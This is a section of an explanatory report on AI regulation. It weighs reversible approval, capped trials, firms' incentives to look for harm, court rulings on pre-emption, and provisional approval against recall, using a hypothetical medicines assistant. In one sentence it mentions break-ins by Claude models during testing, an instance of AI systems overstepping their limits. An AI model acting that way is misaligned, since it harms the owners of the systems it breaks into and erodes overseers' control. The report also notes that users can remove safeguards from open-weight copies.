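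Suppose a developer is deciding whether to build the medicines assistant into the computer systems of a hundred hospitals. The project has an 80 per cent chance of benefiting society by $50 million, including $10 million of profit for the developer. It also has a 20 per cent chance of proving harmful, in which case the assistant would do $100 million of harm if it stayed, and removing it would cost the developer $60 million. A regulator that could reopen the decision would order removal if the assistant proved harmful. Averaged over both outcomes, the developer would lose $4 million, so it would not start.

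If the regulator promised never to reopen the decision, the developer would go ahead and society would gain $20 million on average, even though a bad assistant would stay in place. Society would gain more if the regulator kept the power to remove the assistant and compensated the developer when it did so. A payment of slightly more than $20 million would make the project worthwhile for the developer, and society would gain $28 million on average, ignoring the cost of raising the money.

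A promise not to reopen an approval decision makes sense only if the project is worthwhile on average, much of the gain goes to other people, and the firm cannot be compensated. Such a promise is rarely needed for a hosted model, which the provider can switch off with little loss. The case for one is stronger when customers have rebuilt their own systems around the model.

Firms can also deliberately make reversal more expensive. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that Facebook's integration of its platform with WhatsApp, which it had bought in 2014, made a later break-up costlier. An AI developer could do the same by getting its model into hospitals and government offices before a regulator has enough evidence to act. Publishing the model's weights would make reversal even harder, because no later order could retrieve the copies. A regulator that relies on reversal should therefore control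 these steps as well as the original release.

Their model assumes that the truth becomes clear soon after the project starts, but evidence about AI systems seldom becomes clear that quickly. METR had access to much of Anthropic's private data and still found several plausible interpretations. Learning from a release is also worth more when the project will continue long afterwards. If developers replace an AI model within months, most of the value of learning about it depends on whether the lessons apply to its successor.

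### Limited trials

A government can limit how many people use a system at first, to reduce the harm done while it learns how safe the system is. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend this when society is much less certain than the developer that a system is safe. The regulator caps the number of users, studies the results, and then allows full release or orders withdrawal. If the expected harm is already low enough, the regulator allows full release immediately.

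They prefer a cap on users to making developers pay for harm because developers may be too optimistic. Suppose a release would earn $50 million and might do $1 billion of harm. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 10 per cent and the developer puts it at 1 per cent. Even if the developer must pay for all the harm, it expects to pay only $10 million, so it releases a system that the regulator expects to do $100 million of harm. The regulator could correct this with a larger charge if it knew what the developer believed. But the right charge is higher for a more optimistic developer, so developers would pretend to be pessimistic. A cap works whatever the developer believes and even if it could not pay for the harm.

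A larger trial reveals more but exposes more people. In the model, the chance of learning something useful from a trial with *μ* users is

*(μ/κ)ᵅ*,

where *κ* is the number of users that would guarantee an answer and *α* is less than one. If *κ* is a million and *α* is one half, a trial with 10,000 users has a 10 per cent chance of producing useful information. A trial with 40,000 has a 20 per cent chance. Four times as many people face the risk, but the chance of learning something only doubles.

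Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as a trial of this kind. However, they model all users as alike, whereas Anthropic chose organisations it trusted. Careful defenders can report an AI model's errors, but observing them reveals little about how criminals would use it.

The argument also relies on the regulator's beliefs to evaluate every outcome. If the developer is right that the risk is 1 per cent, the cap needlessly delays a useful product. The case for a trial is therefore strongest when the trial can settle who is right.

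In the model, if release cannot be reversed, the regulator makes a single decision, allowing the system if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms and forbidding it otherwise. In practice, the developer of an open-weight AI model could first offer it as a hosted service and publish the weights later. That trial would reveal ordinary mistakes, but testers would have to check separately what people could do after removing the safeguards from their own copies.

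### How good regulation can stop firms from looking for harm

The developer is often best placed to find a danger early, but it may have no reason to look. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus model a firm that divides its resources between finishing a product and investigating whether it is harmful. They mention a team at OpenAI that worked on long-term risks and was promised 20 per cent of the company's computing power. The team never received that share, and OpenAI later disbanded it.

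The regulator in this model can investigate only after the product is on sale. It can fine the firm once somebody proves harm, and the law may also let it ban a product without proof. Figueroa and colleagues find that if these powers and the regulator's budget lead it to make the best decisions after release, the firm does not investigate.

If the expected harm is smaller than the product's total value, the regulator leaves an unproven product on sale. The firm then prefers not to know about any harm, because discovering it can only bring a fine. If the expected harm is larger, the regulator bans the product unless somebody shows that the harm is tolerable. The firm gains nothing by saving the product this way, because the fines needed to make the regulator investigate properly would take all its profit.

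A government can restore the firm's incentive to investigate by keeping the power to ban unproven products while limiting fines, but the regulator then makes worse decisions. In the paper's numerical examples, with a product worth 2 units to society, accepting worse decisions was worthwhile when the expected harm was 1.65 units but not when it was 1.49. If the expected harm is no greater than the benefit to consumers alone, none of these powers can lead the firm to investigate.

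Competition makes each firm investigate less, because a firm that diverts resources to investigation is more likely to lose the market. But two firms may still be more likely than one to discover a danger. In one example, a monopolist had a 47.5 per cent chance of finding the danger. Two competitors together had a 52 per cent chance when luck largely decided who won the market, and no chance when resources mattered most.

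The model fits products such as asbestos, which a firm cannot easily make safer once it knows about the harm, whereas an AI developer can often fix or restrict its system. If early testing reveals that the medicines assistant fails with six drugs, the developer can restrict it before release and avoid both the injuries and the fines. The model leaves out this reason to investigate. On the other hand, every discovery in the model becomes public, while a real developer might hide what it finds. Protecting whistleblowers and giving outside evaluators access would make findings harder to hide.

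### When quiet months prove little

The economic models also depend on how bad news arrives. In Henry and colleagues' main model, evidence arrives steadily, so confidence in a bad product tends to fall before the product has done all its damage. This fits a medicines assistant that makes frequent small mistakes much better than an AI system that might help cause a single catastrophe.

Suppose a model has an even chance of being bad, and a bad model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each month. After a year without a disaster, the chance that the model is good has risen only from 50 to 53 per cent. A regulator that waited for evidence from use would learn almost nothing until it was too late. Henry and colleagues note that when harm comes as a single event, liability no longer prompts the firm to withdraw the model afterwards, because the harm is already done. The regulator would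 have to order withdrawal, and to prevent a catastrophe it would have to act on warning signs such as near misses and dangerous test results.

Testing can also cause harm, as the break-ins by Claude models showed. Where a test could cause serious damage, the regulator needs a threshold for starting the test as well as for releasing the product.

### Whether approval should bar later lawsuits

A company that has satisfied a regulator may feel that a jury should not be able to overrule the regulator's decision. In American law, pre-emption can prevent this by letting federal law displace a claim under state law. The Supreme Court has reached different results for drugs and medical devices.

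Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of an arm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth. She sued the company, arguing that the label should have warned more strongly against that method of injection. The FDA had approved the label, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court allowed her claim by six votes to three. The company could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission, and Congress had not barred such suits for drugs.

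*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a catheter that burst during heart treatment. The catheter had been through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review of devices. Federal law forbids states to impose device requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones, and the Supreme Court held 8–1 that this barred the patient's claims. Patients can still sue a company for breaking the federal requirements.

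Whether a patient can sue also depends on the type of review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed claims over a device that had gone through the lighter 510(k) review. It noted that the FDA spent about 20 hours on such a review, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval. If the medicines assistant had gone through 510(k) review, as most AI medical devices do, an injured patient could probably sue.

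The Court extended the protection for approved products in June 2026. In *Monsanto v. Durnell*, it held by seven votes to two that federal pesticide law barred a claim that the weedkiller Roundup should have carried a cancer warning (Holland & Knight, 2026). The Environmental Protection Agency had approved the label without one, and the Court treated this approval as a federal labelling requirement that state lawsuits could not alter (Faegre Drinker, 2026). The law firm Dechert expects the reasoning to apply to other products governed by similar statutes, including cosmetics and over-the-counter drugs.

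These results depend mainly on whether Congress wrote a clause displacing state law. The economic model would instead protect products with large benefits for other people. Henry and colleagues put drugs in that group, yet drugs have less protection from liability than devices that pass premarket approval. An AI approval law should therefore state which claims it bars. If it doesn't, the developer of a hosted model will be in much the same position as the company in *Wyeth*, since it can usually add a warning or restriction without permission. That would change if the law required the developer to get permission before altering an approved model.

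Congress could limit a developer's protection from lawsuits to claims about risks that the reviewer examined. If the reviewer approved the medicines assistant after testing it on patients taking up to four drugs, a patient taking six could still sue. The protection should also end if the developer hid evidence or failed to act on new evidence. Otherwise approval would remove one of the developer's main reasons to keep looking for problems.

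The United States protects makers of childhood vaccines in another way. A tax on each dose finances a fund, and injured people must generally claim from the fund before they can sue. A similar fund for AI would compensate people who could not prove that a developer was careless. But a flat tax costs a careful company as much as a careless one, so the fund would need to charge developers of riskier systems more.

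### Two combined designs

A government could give provisional approval after a short review and then let outsiders oppose it. Or it could allow release without approval and rely on a strong power of recall. The figures from the start of this section can show how each design would treat a hosted model and an open-weight model, each with a 70 per cent chance of being good.

Under provisional approval, the review takes one month and stops half of the bad systems. Opponents then have three months to find the flaw in any bad system that got through. During those three months, a hosted model is on general sale, but the developer of an open-weight model may offer it only as a hosted service, which halves its monthly benefit. The developer then publishes the weights. Under free release, both models are available in full from the first day. A recall ends the harm from the hosted model but does not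 reduce the harm from copies of the open-weight one.

The table shows the average value to society over 12 months in millions of dollars, before the cost of running either system.

| Design | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional approval, opponents find every remaining flaw | 63.5 | 53 |
| Provisional approval, opponents miss half of them | 45.5 | 35 |
| Free release, recall after two months | 66 | −24 |
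| Free release, recall after six months | 30 | −24 |

For the hosted model, free release is slightly better if a recall takes two months, but worse if it takes more than about ten weeks, or a little over four months if opponents miss half of the flaws. Waymo and OpenAI have fixed some problems within that time, but NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot took far longer. To act that fast reliably, the government would need prompt incident reports and the power to suspend a system before holding a hearing.

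A strong recall power could also discourage developers from looking for flaws, as Figueroa and colleagues' model suggests. The government could reduce this problem by making the penalty much smaller for developers who report a flaw early and fix it.

For the open-weight model, free release loses $24 million on average, however fast the recall is. Provisional approval does better because the review and the opposition both take place before anyone can copy the weights. But if publishing a bad model also caused an irreversible loss of $600 million, and opponents missed half of the remaining flaws, provisional approval would lose $10 million on average. Keeping the model hosted for the whole year would gain $7 million, provided that hosting prevented the irreversible loss. In that case, the reviewer should allow the hosted service but not the publication of the weights.

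Rivals could still file challenges just to delay the publication of an open-weight model, so the law should extend the three-month window only for opponents who are reasonably likely to succeed. If a developer changes a hosted model during the window, the case should carry over to any version with the same flaw.

Hosted and open-weight models also need different rules on lawsuits. Under free release, nobody has reviewed either kind of model, so no approval could justify protecting the developer. After final approval of a hosted model, some protection is reasonable because the regulator can still withdraw the model. Once an open-weight model is public, the risk of being sued is one of the few reasons its developer still has to warn users and publish a safer version. Shielding that developer would be a mistake, even though the model may greatly benefit other people. Paying for some of the safety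 testing would be a better way to support the model.
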